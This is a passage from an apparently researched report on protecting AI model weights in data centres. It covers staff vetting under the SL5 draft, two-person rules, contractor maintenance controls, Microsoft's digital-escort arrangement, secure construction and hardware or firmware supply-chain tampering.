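Both cases involve engineers who allegedly wanted information, so they provide little evidence about sabotage. The best-known study of sabotage is older and covers other industries. Michelle Keeney and colleagues published *Insider Threat Study: Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* in 2005 for the US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002, using investigators' reports, court records and interviews.

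Most of the saboteurs had held technical jobs. Most acted after a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager, and most had already behaved in ways that worried people around them. Fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked, so removing old accounts promptly is as important as vetting. In most cases the organisation noticed the sabotage only when a system malfunctioned or stopped.

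The sample is biased because it contains only incidents that somebody detected and investigated. A saboteur whose work passed for a hardware fault would not appear in it. The study also had no comparison group of disgruntled employees who did no harm. It is therefore good evidence that saboteurs are usually disgruntled, but it provides almost no evidence about how many disgruntled employees become saboteurs, which a manager needs to know before acting on a warning sign.

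Records of espionage go back further. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), which Katherine Herbig wrote for the US Defense Department, covers 209 people and is based on public sources. Many of them had passed government vetting for a security clearance. Herbig's sample, like Keeney's, is biased because it leaves out people who were never caught. People who steal government secrets may also differ from those who would steal an AI model.

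### The SL5 draft's staff scheme

Thiergart and colleagues propose a private substitute for a government clearance system. It works as follows:

1. The company gives every position one of five sensitivity levels. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of model weights. Managers review these grades every year and whenever a job's duties or access change significantly.
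2. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form that applicants for US security clearances complete. The government form asks about such things as past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts and debts. The company may use only sources that a private employer can lawfully consult.
3. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the candidate and people who know them.
4. Employees sign agreements that become stricter at each stage. SenL-1 and SenL-2 staff promise confidentiality and acknowledge monitoring. SenL-3 adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs, SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves.
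5. The company monitors staff after hiring them. This ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lower levels to close monitoring of what SenL-5 staff do on protected systems. Warning signs can lead the company to suspend someone's access.
6. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shortens to 13 months at SenL-5. It screens people sooner if they move to a higher level or if monitoring raises a concern.

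The strictest rules apply to "Red Zones", the areas where computers may store or process protected information. SenL-5 staff may enter one unescorted, but everyone else, from SenL-4 staff to visiting contractors, needs a SenL-5 escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times under *two-person integrity*, a rule that no one may be alone with a sensitive asset or carry out a sensitive action alone. Each entrance has a pair of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague.

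The rescreening intervals differ less between levels than they seem to. Over five years, the company would rescreen a SenL-1 employee three times and a SenL-5 employee four times, so most of the extra protection at SenL-5 has to come from the interviews and monitoring. Both intervals are short by government standards. The US Department of Energy's headquarters security manual, DOE (2020), listed reinvestigation only every 15 years for staff with the lowest of three levels of US clearance. Frequent checks help with people who change after they are hired, but only if the checks can detect the change. A credit report may show a new debt, but it won't show a threat to a cousin abroad.

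The Red Zone rule also requires many staff. If a zone needs two people around the clock, the company must cover 336 hours of work a week. That takes between eight and nine people working 40 hours each, or about ten allowing for holidays and illness. Since all the hardware on the protected network sits in Red Zones, a large campus might need far more SenL-5 staff than the term "custodian" suggests.

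Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company that started vetting only after that decision would be tempted to let people work before their checks were complete. The draft permits this provisional access if the company adds other safeguards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is stricter about nuclear secrets, since only its commissioners may grant temporary access to what the law calls Restricted Data.

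### Nuclear reliability programmes

The nuclear industry has decades of experience overseeing trusted staff. The US Department of Energy runs a Human Reliability Program for people with access to nuclear weapons, weapons material and certain related facilities. They must hold a clearance, and each year a supervisor also reviews their conduct, medical staff assess them physically and psychologically, and managers and security officials decide whether to recertify them. The department also tests them at random for drugs and alcohol. Supervisors who see a safety or security concern must immediately remove the person from sensitive duties.

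This programme looks for unreliability as well as disloyalty. It can therefore catch a loyal technician who is drunk or in a mental-health crisis and might shut down a cooling plant. The SL5 draft itself requires no medical assessments or drug tests, although it leaves detailed vetting procedures to a separate document. A company that fears a stoppage as much as a theft should probably consider similar checks, at least for staff who handle power and cooling.

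Nuclear two-person rules also require more than the presence of two people. In the US military's version, each person must be able to recognise when the other does something wrong or unauthorised. A guard paired with an engineer in a data centre could not do this, because the guard would not understand what was happening on the screen. Managers can also weigh and count nuclear material, so they have some chance of discovering a theft later, whereas copying a file leaves nothing missing. The second person in a data centre therefore has to notice the act itself, which is harder.

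Government programmes are more intrusive than most private employers could be, but they also give staff more protection. DOE uses 13 published criteria to decide who may hold a clearance, and the NRC has hearing procedures for disputed cases. By contrast, an employee of an AI company may never learn why their application for a SenL-5 post failed.

### Some illustrative arithmetic

Nobody knows how many people at a given data centre are disloyal, so the numbers in this part are invented. They are still useful for seeing how the measures behave.

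If each person with access has a probability p of turning disloyal in a given year, the chance that at least one of n people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, that chance is 18% for 200 people and 2% for 20. Over five years, it rises to about 63% and 10%. Cutting the number of people with access therefore looks very worthwhile, and it doesn't require judging anyone's character.

The formula assumes that people turn independently and that p stays the same when the group shrinks. A foreign intelligence service could make the second assumption false, because with 20 people to target instead of 200, it can put ten times as much effort into each. If that raised p to 1%, the yearly risk would be back at 18%. Extra effort probably has diminishing returns, so a smaller group should still be safer, but by less than the formula implies.

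When disloyalty is rare, even an accurate screen can flag mostly loyal people. Suppose one of 200 staff is disloyal, and a screen catches 90% of disloyal people but wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones. On average it flags 0.9 disloyal people and 9.95 loyal ones, so only about 8% of those flagged are disloyal. A manager who fired everyone flagged would dismiss about ten loyal people and still have a 10% chance of missing the disloyal one.

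A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. If interviewers gave the flagged people a separate test with the same error rates, the average list would shrink to about 1.3 people, about 62% of whom would be disloyal. Adding the test would also increase misses, because the disloyal person would have a 19% chance of passing at least one of the two tests. Two questionnaires about the same debts would not achieve this improvement, because they would tend to produce the same errors.

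So a flag should normally lead to another look or a temporary move to less sensitive work, not to dismissal. The sabotage study also supports this, because most of its attackers acted after a bad experience at work. A false accusation is a very bad experience, and it is especially risky when the person already knows how the systems work.

In theory, two-person integrity works much better. If 2 of 200 people are disloyal, only one of the 19,900 possible pairs (200 × 199 ÷ 2) consists of both of them. Over 1,000 random pairings, or nearly a year with one pair on each of three daily shifts, the chance that the two ever work together is about 5%.

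That protection depends on the rota being random. If one of the two disloyal people draws up the rota, that person can pair the two of them on a chosen night, and the chance rises from 1 in 19,900 to certainty. Even if they only get themselves onto the same night team of ten, they are one of 45 possible pairs and have an even chance of working together within about 31 shifts.

The person who writes the rota therefore has a sensitive job, even if they never touch a server. A company that graded positions only by computer access could easily overlook this. Thiergart and colleagues' draft includes advice to consider rotating the duties of people who approve actions jointly, to make collusion harder. A company could go further by having someone outside the team draw the rota's pairs at random shortly before each shift. It should also record every swap and investigate why the same two people are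 repeatedly paired.

If two conspirators are already inside, shrinking the group makes them more likely to be paired with each other. In a group of 20, they would be one of 190 possible pairs and would almost certainly be put together within 1,000 shifts. But if each person has a 0.1% risk of turning in a given year, the chance that two or more turn independently in the same year is only about 1 in 5,300 for a group of 20, compared with about 1 in 57 for a group of 200. The greater worry is that they do not turn independently, because one recruits the other or the same foreign service recruits both.

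### Limits and objections

A private employer cannot look up a candidate in intelligence files. It may also struggle to check the background of someone who has lived in a country whose government controls the records, and that government may be the one most able to pressure the candidate. Thiergart and colleagues list whether private vetting is adequate as an open question, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect some of the measures needed against the most capable states to require government support and years of preparation.

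Government help would still leave gaps. In 2013 Aaron Alexis, a federal contractor with a Secret clearance, murdered 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard (ClearanceJobs, 2025). His crime was very different from stealing a model, but it shows that a clearance is a judgement about someone's past and may be a poor predictor of what they will do next.

The disclosure form raises a serious privacy objection, because it collects the facts a blackmailer would want and a breach could expose thousands of people at once. In 2015 the US government's Office of Personnel Management reported the theft of about 22.1 million personnel-security records in attacks that ClearanceJobs attributes to China. An attacker who stole similar files from an AI company could use them to choose which staff to approach. The company could reduce this risk by keeping the files off its main network and deleting the details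 once it has made a decision. It could also ask SenL-1 staff fewer questions, since giving the same long form to people with ordinary corporate access seems hard to justify.

Monitoring raises similar concerns. Personnel records are among the best sources of warning signs, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues, but the SL5 draft warns that using them could cause significant privacy problems and calls for lawyers to be involved. Monitoring what someone does on a server that holds model weights is easier to defend than monitoring their private messages, and probably more useful, because far fewer innocent actions look suspicious on the server.

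Vetting can also turn into discrimination by nationality. Both defendants in the AI-company cases are foreign nationals, but two cases, one of them unproven, can't justify a ban on hiring foreign nationals. Most of the American spies in Herbig's study were citizens by birth, although this partly reflects who could get a clearance. Even if foreign nationals had twice the risk assumed above, or 0.2% a year, 499 of every 500 people excluded by a ban would have done nothing wrong that year. AI companies also rely heavily on foreign-born researchers, and US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin.

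Some foreign ties still matter, since a government can more easily threaten a person's family if the family lives under its rule. The fairer approach is to ask everyone about specific ties and judge how much pressure they create. An American with a spouse in Moscow may then deserve more attention than a Russian with no one left there. One stated objective of an older DOE manual is to prevent vetting from being used for reprisal or discrimination. AI companies could adopt the same principle and let someone outside the hiring team hear appeals.

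The last objection is that good candidates will refuse the job. An engineer who can work from anywhere at one company may not accept a job at another that requires travel notices and foreign-contact reports and imposes restrictions after they leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that their top levels would limit remote work, travel and communication, and would substantially affect ordinary research. The best response is to put few people in the strictest level and pay them well for the inconvenience. That will be difficult while every technician who enters a Red Zone alongside one colleague needs SenL-5, so companies have a strong reason to design data centres that need fewer people inside.

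## Contractors who build, maintain and support the facility

A data centre with a small permanent staff still needs people to replace its batteries, repair its chillers and fix its software, and many of them work for other companies. Some are on site for only an afternoon, and others connect from another country and never visit. The operator did not hire these people and may know little about them, so it relies more on supervising each job than on vetting.

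For US government systems, the rules for this supervision come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, or "controls". FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves commercial cloud services for government use, sets out the 28 maintenance controls and additions in *Maintenance (MA)*. It assigns many of them to three classes of service, from B (the least demanding) to D. MA-5 covers the people who do maintenance, and MA-4 covers maintenance over a network.

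### A maintenance visit

Suppose a network switch fails in a hall that holds model weights, and the manufacturer has to send a technician. A careful operator would handle the visit roughly like this:

1. The operator approves the job before anyone travels. MA-5 requires a list of authorised maintenance companies or people, and staff compare the request with it. They should also confirm the appointment through a contact they already had at the manufacturer, because an impostor's email would give the impostor's phone number.
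2. A guard checks the technician's identity against the approved job. If the technician lacks the authorisation to work on the system alone, MA-5 requires a supervisor who has it and who is technically competent.
3. Staff prepare the equipment. An addition to MA-5, for technicians who are foreign or lack a clearance, requires the operator to wipe the system's temporary memory and to remove or disconnect its permanent storage.
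4. Staff inspect the technician's tools and scan any diagnostic software for malicious code. They note the serial numbers of spare parts, although this won't reveal a part that someone tampered with earlier.
5. The technician replaces the switch while the escort watches.
6. Staff test any security measures that the job might have affected. The new switch should, for instance, block the same traffic as the old one.
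7. Before the technician leaves, staff check whether the old switch or any of the tools hold the operator's data. If they do, staff erase the data, destroy the device or keep it on site, unless a designated official grants an exemption.
8. The operator files a record. NIST's commentary, reproduced in *MA - Maintenance*, suggests including the date and time, the work, the names of the technician and the escort, and any parts that the technician removed or replaced.

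Wiping and disconnecting the equipment would protect the data best, but it is also the hardest step. Disconnecting the storage from part of a training cluster might force the operator to halt the whole training run. NIST therefore lets operators define other measures for components they cannot wipe or disconnect, and FedRAMP requires this step only for Class D services. Class C services need only the qualified escort, so many data centres rely heavily on that person.

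### A remote support session

According to *MA-4 Nonlocal Maintenance*, an online copy of NIST's text, maintenance is "nonlocal" whenever someone does it through a network, even an internal one. The same control may therefore apply to an engineer in the next building and to one on another continent.

The operator first approves the session, as it would a visit, and should know who will connect, to which machine and why. The engineer then proves their identity in at least two ways, such as a physical token and a fingerprint. Open Security Architecture, another copy of the catalogue, notes that the operator may issue a login that works only once or for a short time.

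An engineer's own computer may carry malicious code. For Class D services, it must be about as secure as the system under repair. Alternatively, the operator can remove the faulty component, wipe it, let the engineer work on it separately, and inspect it before reconnecting it.

The operator monitors the session, keeps a record of it, and closes the connection when the work is finished so that the technician no longer has access.

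NIST offers further additions to MA-4. One requires approval for each session, another requires a check that the connection has closed, and a third requires a review of the session logs for odd behaviour. Unreviewed logs can help investigators after an incident but won't prevent one. FedRAMP includes none of these additions in any of its three classes, though its general logging rules may cover part of the gap.

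### Microsoft's digital escorts

For nearly a decade, engineers in China helped Microsoft maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The systems held the department's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, revealed the arrangement in July 2025.

The department's rules allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle such data. Microsoft had a global workforce and wanted to use it. Indy Crowley, then a senior programme manager at the company, told ProPublica that defence officials had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the cloud. Crowley said this would have made the service prohibitively expensive, and that hiring escorts was "the path of least resistance". Microsoft began using escorts around 2016.

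The foreign engineers worked on the department's systems only through US workers with security clearances, known as digital escorts. When an engineer took on a support request, an escort joined the engineer in an online meeting. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or reading logs to find a fault, and sent the commands, which the escort copied and pasted into the federal cloud.

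Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied them, advertised a post in January 2025 with pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, while specific technical skills were "highly preferred" or "nice to have". The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of the escorts told ProPublica.

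That escort worked for one contractor, and other teams may have been better prepared. Insight Global said it tested candidates' skills and trained them. But Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said that escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. His admission is more convincing because he was defending the system and thought the possible disruption was limited. NIST had foreseen the problem, since its rule for technicians without clearances requires escorts to be "technically qualified".

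Several people warned Microsoft or the government. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. The inspector general of the department's IT agency took sworn testimony, closed the case that August and referred the matter to management. When ProPublica asked about digital escorts a year later, the agency's spokesperson had trouble finding anyone who had heard of them.

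### Microsoft's defence and its security plan

Microsoft said that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that it trained the escorts to protect both. A Microsoft employee in the US also reviewed requests under a process called Lockbox, and automated tools checked code for vulnerabilities. These checks may have caught problems that the escorts missed, but outsiders can't tell because Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox worked. The claim about direct access is accurate, but it is not very reassuring if the escorts paste in whatever the engineers send.

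Crowley had a better argument. He said a FedRAMP official he had asked could not be sure whether only US citizens had worked on the code in other suppliers' products, such as IBM's. Governments do rely on a lot of software that foreigners wrote. But a finished product usually goes through testing and reaches many customers in the same form, so any of them might notice a problem, whereas a command in a support session takes effect at once on one customer's system.

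Microsoft also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. In August 2025 ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company had sent to the department's IT agency that February. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page document, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel". It did not say that those personnel could be foreigners working abroad or that the escorts might work for a staffing company, and it did not mention its operations in China.

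The agency accepted the plan. An outside assessor, Kratos, was supposed to check Microsoft's compliance, but Microsoft hired and paid it, as FedRAMP's process allows. Microsoft demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos strongly denies that payment affects its conclusions. Even if that is true, a company that dislikes an assessor's conclusions can presumably choose another assessor next time.

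Government reviewers can also have too little effect. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, report that FedRAMP authorised GCC High, another Microsoft government cloud, even though federal evaluators in late 2024 lacked confidence in its security because Microsoft had not documented it properly.

No public evidence shows that any engineer used the escort arrangement to steal data or damage a system. Chinese hackers took about 60,000 State Department emails from Microsoft's cloud in 2023, but the official report on that attack did not mention digital escorts. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because some of the escorts who were supposed to report suspicious activity could not recognise it.

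### The Pentagon's new rules

Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it would stop using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica then found that engineers in China had also helped maintain systems for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Microsoft suggested it would make the same change for them. Amazon and Oracle said they did not use support staff in China for federal customers, and Google said it had no digital escorts.

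In August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern over a "breach of trust", a milder step than a notice that could lead to contract termination. ProPublica reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers in China had compromised national security.

The Pentagon changed its cloud security rules the following month. According to ProPublica, the rules now allow only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems, and escorts must be qualified in the technology concerned. Companies must also keep logs that identify the escort, the engineer and the engineer's country, and record each command and changed setting. An engineer in India could still work through a qualified escort under these rules.

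Congress turned the ban into law in December 2025. ProPublica reported that the defence secretary must now bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud, and must brief Congress on the changes every year until 2029. These people can no longer have access even if a US citizen supervises them, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

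Accounts of the law disagree about whom it covers. GovWin IQ describes a ban on citizens of those countries, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located there. The first version would cover a Chinese citizen in Seattle, and the second a French citizen in Shanghai. Location is probably the more useful test, because the Chinese police can pressure an engineer of any nationality in Shanghai. It would still miss a Chinese citizen abroad who could be pressured through parents in China.

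The Pentagon revised its rules again in June 2026. The security consultancy InfusionPoints explains in *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) that the new version allows escorts for people who enter a building without electronic access, such as cleaners and delivery workers. Anyone who can run commands, see protected information or provide technical support must meet the personnel requirements themselves, including a background investigation. If InfusionPoints reads the guide correctly, the Pentagon has largely abandoned digital escorts. Providers whose staff don't yet qualify can agree a transition plan, so the practice may continue for some time.

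In March 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General began an audit of cloud access by contractors in "countries of concern" (*Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments*, 2026). Neither that audit nor Hegseth's investigation has led to a public finding that anyone misused the escort system.

### What an escort has to be able to do

An escort, like the second person under a nuclear two-person rule, has to recognise harmful work and stop it in time. Microsoft's escorts were in a good position to stop an attack, because nothing ran until they pasted it, but they were poorly equipped to recognise one. An expert who stands beside a technician may recognise harmful work but be too late to stop it, because pulling out the wrong cable takes about a second.

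| Escort | Recognising harmful work | Stopping it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Digital escort with little training | Low | High: nothing runs until the escort enters it |
| Guard beside a visiting technician | Low | Medium: can remove the technician, but perhaps too late |
| Engineer beside a visiting technician | High for familiar equipment | Medium: some actions are instant |
| Engineer who reviews commands before they run | High for familiar systems | High |

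The chance of preventing harm is the chance of recognising it multiplied by the chance of then stopping it in time. Suppose a digital escort recognises 5% of harmful commands and can stop every one of those, while an engineer beside a technician recognises 80% of harmful actions but stops only half of those in time. The digital escort prevents 5% of the harm and the engineer prevents 40%. The digital escort could prevent more only by recognising more harmful commands, since they can already stop every one they recognise.

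An unskilled escort can still have some value. Erickson said that escorting provides "a recording and a witness", which may deter an engineer who expects to get caught. Deterrence works less well against someone who acts for a foreign government and lives beyond the reach of American courts.

If escorts had to understand the system as well as the engineers do, they could perhaps do the repairs themselves, and the company would no longer save money by using staff abroad. The Insight Global escort also said that the work varied too much for anyone to learn all of it. But checking a repair is usually easier than working out what is wrong, so an escort does not need to know everything the engineer knows. A company can make the escort's job easier by approving routine commands in advance and sending only unusual ones to a specialist.

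Thiergart and colleagues put more weight on trust. They require a SenL-5 escort for all visitors to a Red Zone, including vendors, and the company must log everything the vendors do. But the rule does not mention technical skill, and a SenL-5 researcher who is an expert on a model's weights may know nothing about the coolant pump that a vendor has come to repair. The full standard is supposed to build on existing government controls, which do require technical skill, but a company that read only the new rules could repeat Microsoft's mistake of using escorts who don't understand the work they supervise, even if its escorts were better vetted.

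The draft also rules out the conditions under which digital escorts worked. Its protected network has no connection to outside networks, so a vendor cannot open a remote session from abroad. In the parts of the network with direct access to the most sensitive weights, all code must be tested and digitally signed before it runs, and the draft prohibits interactive coding, so an escort could not paste in an engineer's command. Someone has to review the command beforehand, with more time and better tools than an escort has. This will slow repairs, and staff will be tempted to make exceptions during an outage.

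### Power, cooling and building controls

An addition to NIST's MA-5 control covers people who work near a computer system but not on it, such as contractors who service batteries, generators and chillers. It requires those who work unescorted to hold the necessary access authorisations. None of FedRAMP's three classes includes this addition, although general rules about entering the building still apply.

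In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon showed how much damage this kind of work can do. Workers were moving the lithium-ion batteries that supplied backup power away from the servers, partly to reduce the fire risk, when one ignited. By the government's first count, the fire knocked out 96 systems directly, and officials shut down another 551 to protect them. It also destroyed a storage service that held about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, and the government had no copy elsewhere. Nobody has shown that the workers meant any harm.

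At Aurora, staff and contractors caused an outage at an exchange, but its data survived. The Daejeon workers did not need to log in to any system, yet their work led to the permanent loss of files. Someone with access to the power system can therefore destroy data without being able to read it. A copy of the files in another building would have limited the loss, whatever caused the fire.

Operators often rely on duplicate equipment to keep a site running after a contractor's mistake, but contractors who work on both copies can disable both. Suppose a site has two power systems and can run on either. If separate crews each have a 1% chance of disabling the system they service, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If one crew services both on the same day from the same faulty instructions, the chance may be close to 1 in 100. Operators should therefore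 finish and test one system before work starts on the other, and preferably use a different crew for each.

Written procedures can serve the same purpose as reviewing commands in advance. The contractor lists each step, its expected result and how to reverse it, and an engineer who knows the equipment approves the list. The escort can then compare the work with the list and stop it at the first difference. Aurora is a reminder that a procedure helps only if people follow it. The escort should have the authority to stop the job without first calling a manager, since a cooling failure can become serious within minutes.

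Many chillers and power systems also accept remote connections from the companies that maintain them. Operators need to approve, monitor and close these sessions as they would sessions on servers. If the building's controls share a network with its computers, an intruder may be able to reach the data through them. In 2013 thieves entered the network of Target, an American retailer, with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and stole about 40 million payment card numbers. Separating the networks would make such a theft harder, but a contractor could still turn off the cooling.

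### Builders in Moscow and Addis Ababa

Construction contractors can put things inside the walls before anyone moves in, which later visitors can rarely do. For example, Soviet workers began building a new office block for the US embassy in Moscow in 1979, and they made many of its concrete parts off site, where Americans could not inspect them properly. In 1985, after investigators found listening devices built into the structure, the US government stopped the work and sent the Soviet workers away.

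By then the devices were part of the building. American officials argued for years about whether to demolish it. In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, gave the US ambassador plans of the listening system, but the Americans could not be sure the plans were complete. They eventually removed the top two floors and built four new ones, using American workers and imported materials. The building opened in 2000, about 15 years after the original work stopped.

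The evidence is much weaker for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and a Chinese state company built. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that data had travelled from the building's servers to Shanghai every night between 2012 and 2017. It relied on unnamed sources, who said technicians had noticed heavy traffic between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were almost empty. China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd, and the organisation's chairman also rejected it. No public technical evidence has confirmed or disproved the report.

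If *Le Monde* was right, the problem at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa lay mostly in the computer systems that came with the building. Replacing servers, as the African Union reportedly did, is easier than replacing a load-bearing column, the problem the Americans faced at their Moscow embassy. Operators that take over a finished data centre should therefore worry most about the parts they cannot remove or inspect later.

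Hidden cables, weak doors and unrecorded openings are more relevant to a data centre than a microphone in a concrete wall, which may be less useful there than it was in an embassy. Cooling fans would drown out most conversations, and listening nearby does not make encrypted data readable. Builders also leave knowing in detail where the power and cooling lines run, which could help someone shut down the site. Many data-centre companies now order power and cooling units as factory-made modules, so some of the construction happens out of the operator's sight, as it did in Moscow.

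### Building a secure room

The US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive information, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, treats construction as part of the room's security. Before work begins, a site security manager writes a construction security plan and a government official approves it. The plan covers who may work on the room, how materials reach the site, how staff guard those materials, and when inspectors check the work. Inspectors have to see some parts of the work before builders cover them, because a photograph of a finished wall shows little of what is inside it.

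Inside the United States, construction companies normally have to use US citizens or permanent residents to build rooms for protected information. The rules are stricter abroad, where trained observers and cleared guards may watch the builders. An agency can't use a room for protected information until an official has inspected and accredited it.

Thiergart and colleagues adapt the standard for their Red Zones. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and the draft bans windows unless safety codes require them. Pipes, ducts and power lines must not leave gaps in the barrier. Shielding keeps radio signals from escaping, and separate power conditioning prevents anyone from learning about the computing from the electricity supply. The room also needs motion detectors and alarms on every entry point. Guards must respond within five minutes if protected material is accessible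 outside locked containers, as it presumably would be in a hall of running servers.

In the draft, the company's chief security officer or a site security manager replaces the government official who accredits the room. This is practical because no government body currently does the job for private AI companies. But it lets a company approve its own building, an even closer relationship than the one between Microsoft and Kratos. The board could reduce this conflict of interest by hiring an outside inspector who reports directly to it and whom the construction managers cannot dismiss.

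Size is another difficulty. Builders have mostly used ICD 705 for offices and meeting rooms, but an AI data hall may need large coolant pipes and enough electricity for a town. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that AI data centres may require an updated version of the standard. They also let companies apply only part of it, depending on whether they want to prevent sabotage as well as the theft of weights. One sensible design would keep the chillers and transformers outside the Red Zone, so that the contractors who service them never need a SenL-5 escort. That equipment would then need its own guards and duplicates, because the servers depend on it and the Red Zone's walls would not protect it.

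Many of these features are expensive to add once a building is full of machines, so the draft lists them among the things companies should plan years ahead. They can also deteriorate. An electrician who drills through a shielded wall for a new cable may leave a gap that nobody notices for years, so staff should reinspect the wall after every such job.

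## Hardware delivery and firmware updates

An attacker can gain access to a data centre without going there by altering a server before it arrives or its firmware afterwards. A technician has to get past a guard on every visit, but the operator orders the server and connects it to important networks. The maker then supplies firmware for it for years.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that intense demand for AI hardware has shortened design cycles and left the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. With so few suppliers, a buyer who distrusts one accelerator maker may have no good alternative.

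### From the factory to the rack

Suppose an operator orders a server for a hall that holds model weights. People could tamper with it at several points, and a different check applies at each:

1. A manufacturer makes the chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip at this stage can install a back door (a hidden way in) that bypasses all other security. Buyers can hardly search billions of transistors for one, so the main check is the choice of manufacturer. The SL5 draft calls for lists of approved bidders and manufacturers.
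2. A factory assembles the server and loads its first firmware. A worker there could fit a counterfeit part or load altered code. Under the draft, subcontractors must accept the same security terms as the main supplier, and the buyer also looks into suppliers four or five steps removed.
3. Hauliers, warehouses and customs officers handle the crate. Numbered seals will reveal a clumsy opening, but a well-equipped state may be able to copy them.
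4. Staff at the loading dock compare the seals, serial numbers and parts with a list that the maker sent separately. For critical components, the draft suggests X-rays, analysis of the materials and electrical tests.
5. Engineers run the server on an isolated network and install fresh firmware before they accept it. The draft also requires tests on a sample of accelerators. These confirm that the rest of the server cannot read a chip's protected memory, that the chip's signed reports about itself are valid, and that it rejects unsigned code.
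6. Staff install the server in its rack. Spare parts and repaired boards arrive later by the same route, often in a hurry because something has broken, and they need the same checks.

Sample testing is much better at detecting widespread tampering than targeted tampering. If 1% of a large delivery is altered, and the test always recognises an altered chip, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If an attacker altered only 10 chips out of 100,000, even a sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including one. The tests in the draft check that a chip's defences work, but this does not prove that nothing was added, and a chip with a back door that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal would pass.

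Operators can make targeted tampering harder by hiding where each machine will go. Suppose a company buys 1,000 identical servers and draws 50 at random for its most sensitive hall. An attacker who altered one server would have a 5% chance of getting it into that hall, and would have to alter 14 for a better than even chance of getting at least one in. Altering that many takes more work and makes inspectors more likely to find an altered server.

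### Documented interception and the Supermicro report

The best evidence of tampering in transit concerns the United States. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 document from the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked by Edward Snowden. It described how agency staff diverted shipments of network equipment on their way to surveillance targets, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph showed staff opening a box from the American equipment maker Cisco. Cisco later shipped some orders to addresses with no obvious link to the customer. Like drawing servers at random, this makes it harder for an attacker to know which equipment to tamper with.

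Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to find out whether buyers were diverting them to China. A tracker is far less harmful than an implant, but installing one requires similar access to the shipment.

A better-known story has much weaker support. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards while they were being made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by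 its reporting and published a further article in 2021.

Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. This is not conclusive, since a targeted operation would have left most boards clean, but many researchers have had the boards and a strong reason to look. Bloomberg's report should therefore count as an unproven allegation, while the NSA's interceptions count as established. An attacker would also have found it easier to alter the firmware, which can do much of what an added chip can and doesn't show up on an X-ray. Supermicro's boards did have serious firmware flaws, described below, but those look like ordinary programming errors and don't support Bloomberg's account.

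### How an update reaches a server

Firmware makers protect their updates with digital signatures. The maker uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature for each update. Every device holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. If anyone changes the update after the maker signs it, the check fails.

| Step | Who holds power | What a compromise yields | Main check |
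|---|---|---|---|
| Building | The maker's programmers, and the outsiders whose code they reuse | Malicious code in every copy, under a genuine signature | Code review; independent rebuilding |
| Signing | Anyone who can use the private key | The ability to make any code look genuine | Strict custody of the key |
| Distribution | Whoever runs the download servers | Usually little, though they can withhold an update or offer an old one | Signatures and version numbers |
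| Verification | The makers of the code and hardware that check signatures | A device that accepts forged updates | A root of trust |
| Installation | The operator's administrators, or a supplier that installs updates automatically | Choice of when and where to install; can stop many machines at once | Testing and gradual installation |
| Attestation | Holders of the device's signing key, and whoever compares the results | Altered firmware that passes as genuine | Keys locked in hardware; a separate team to compare |

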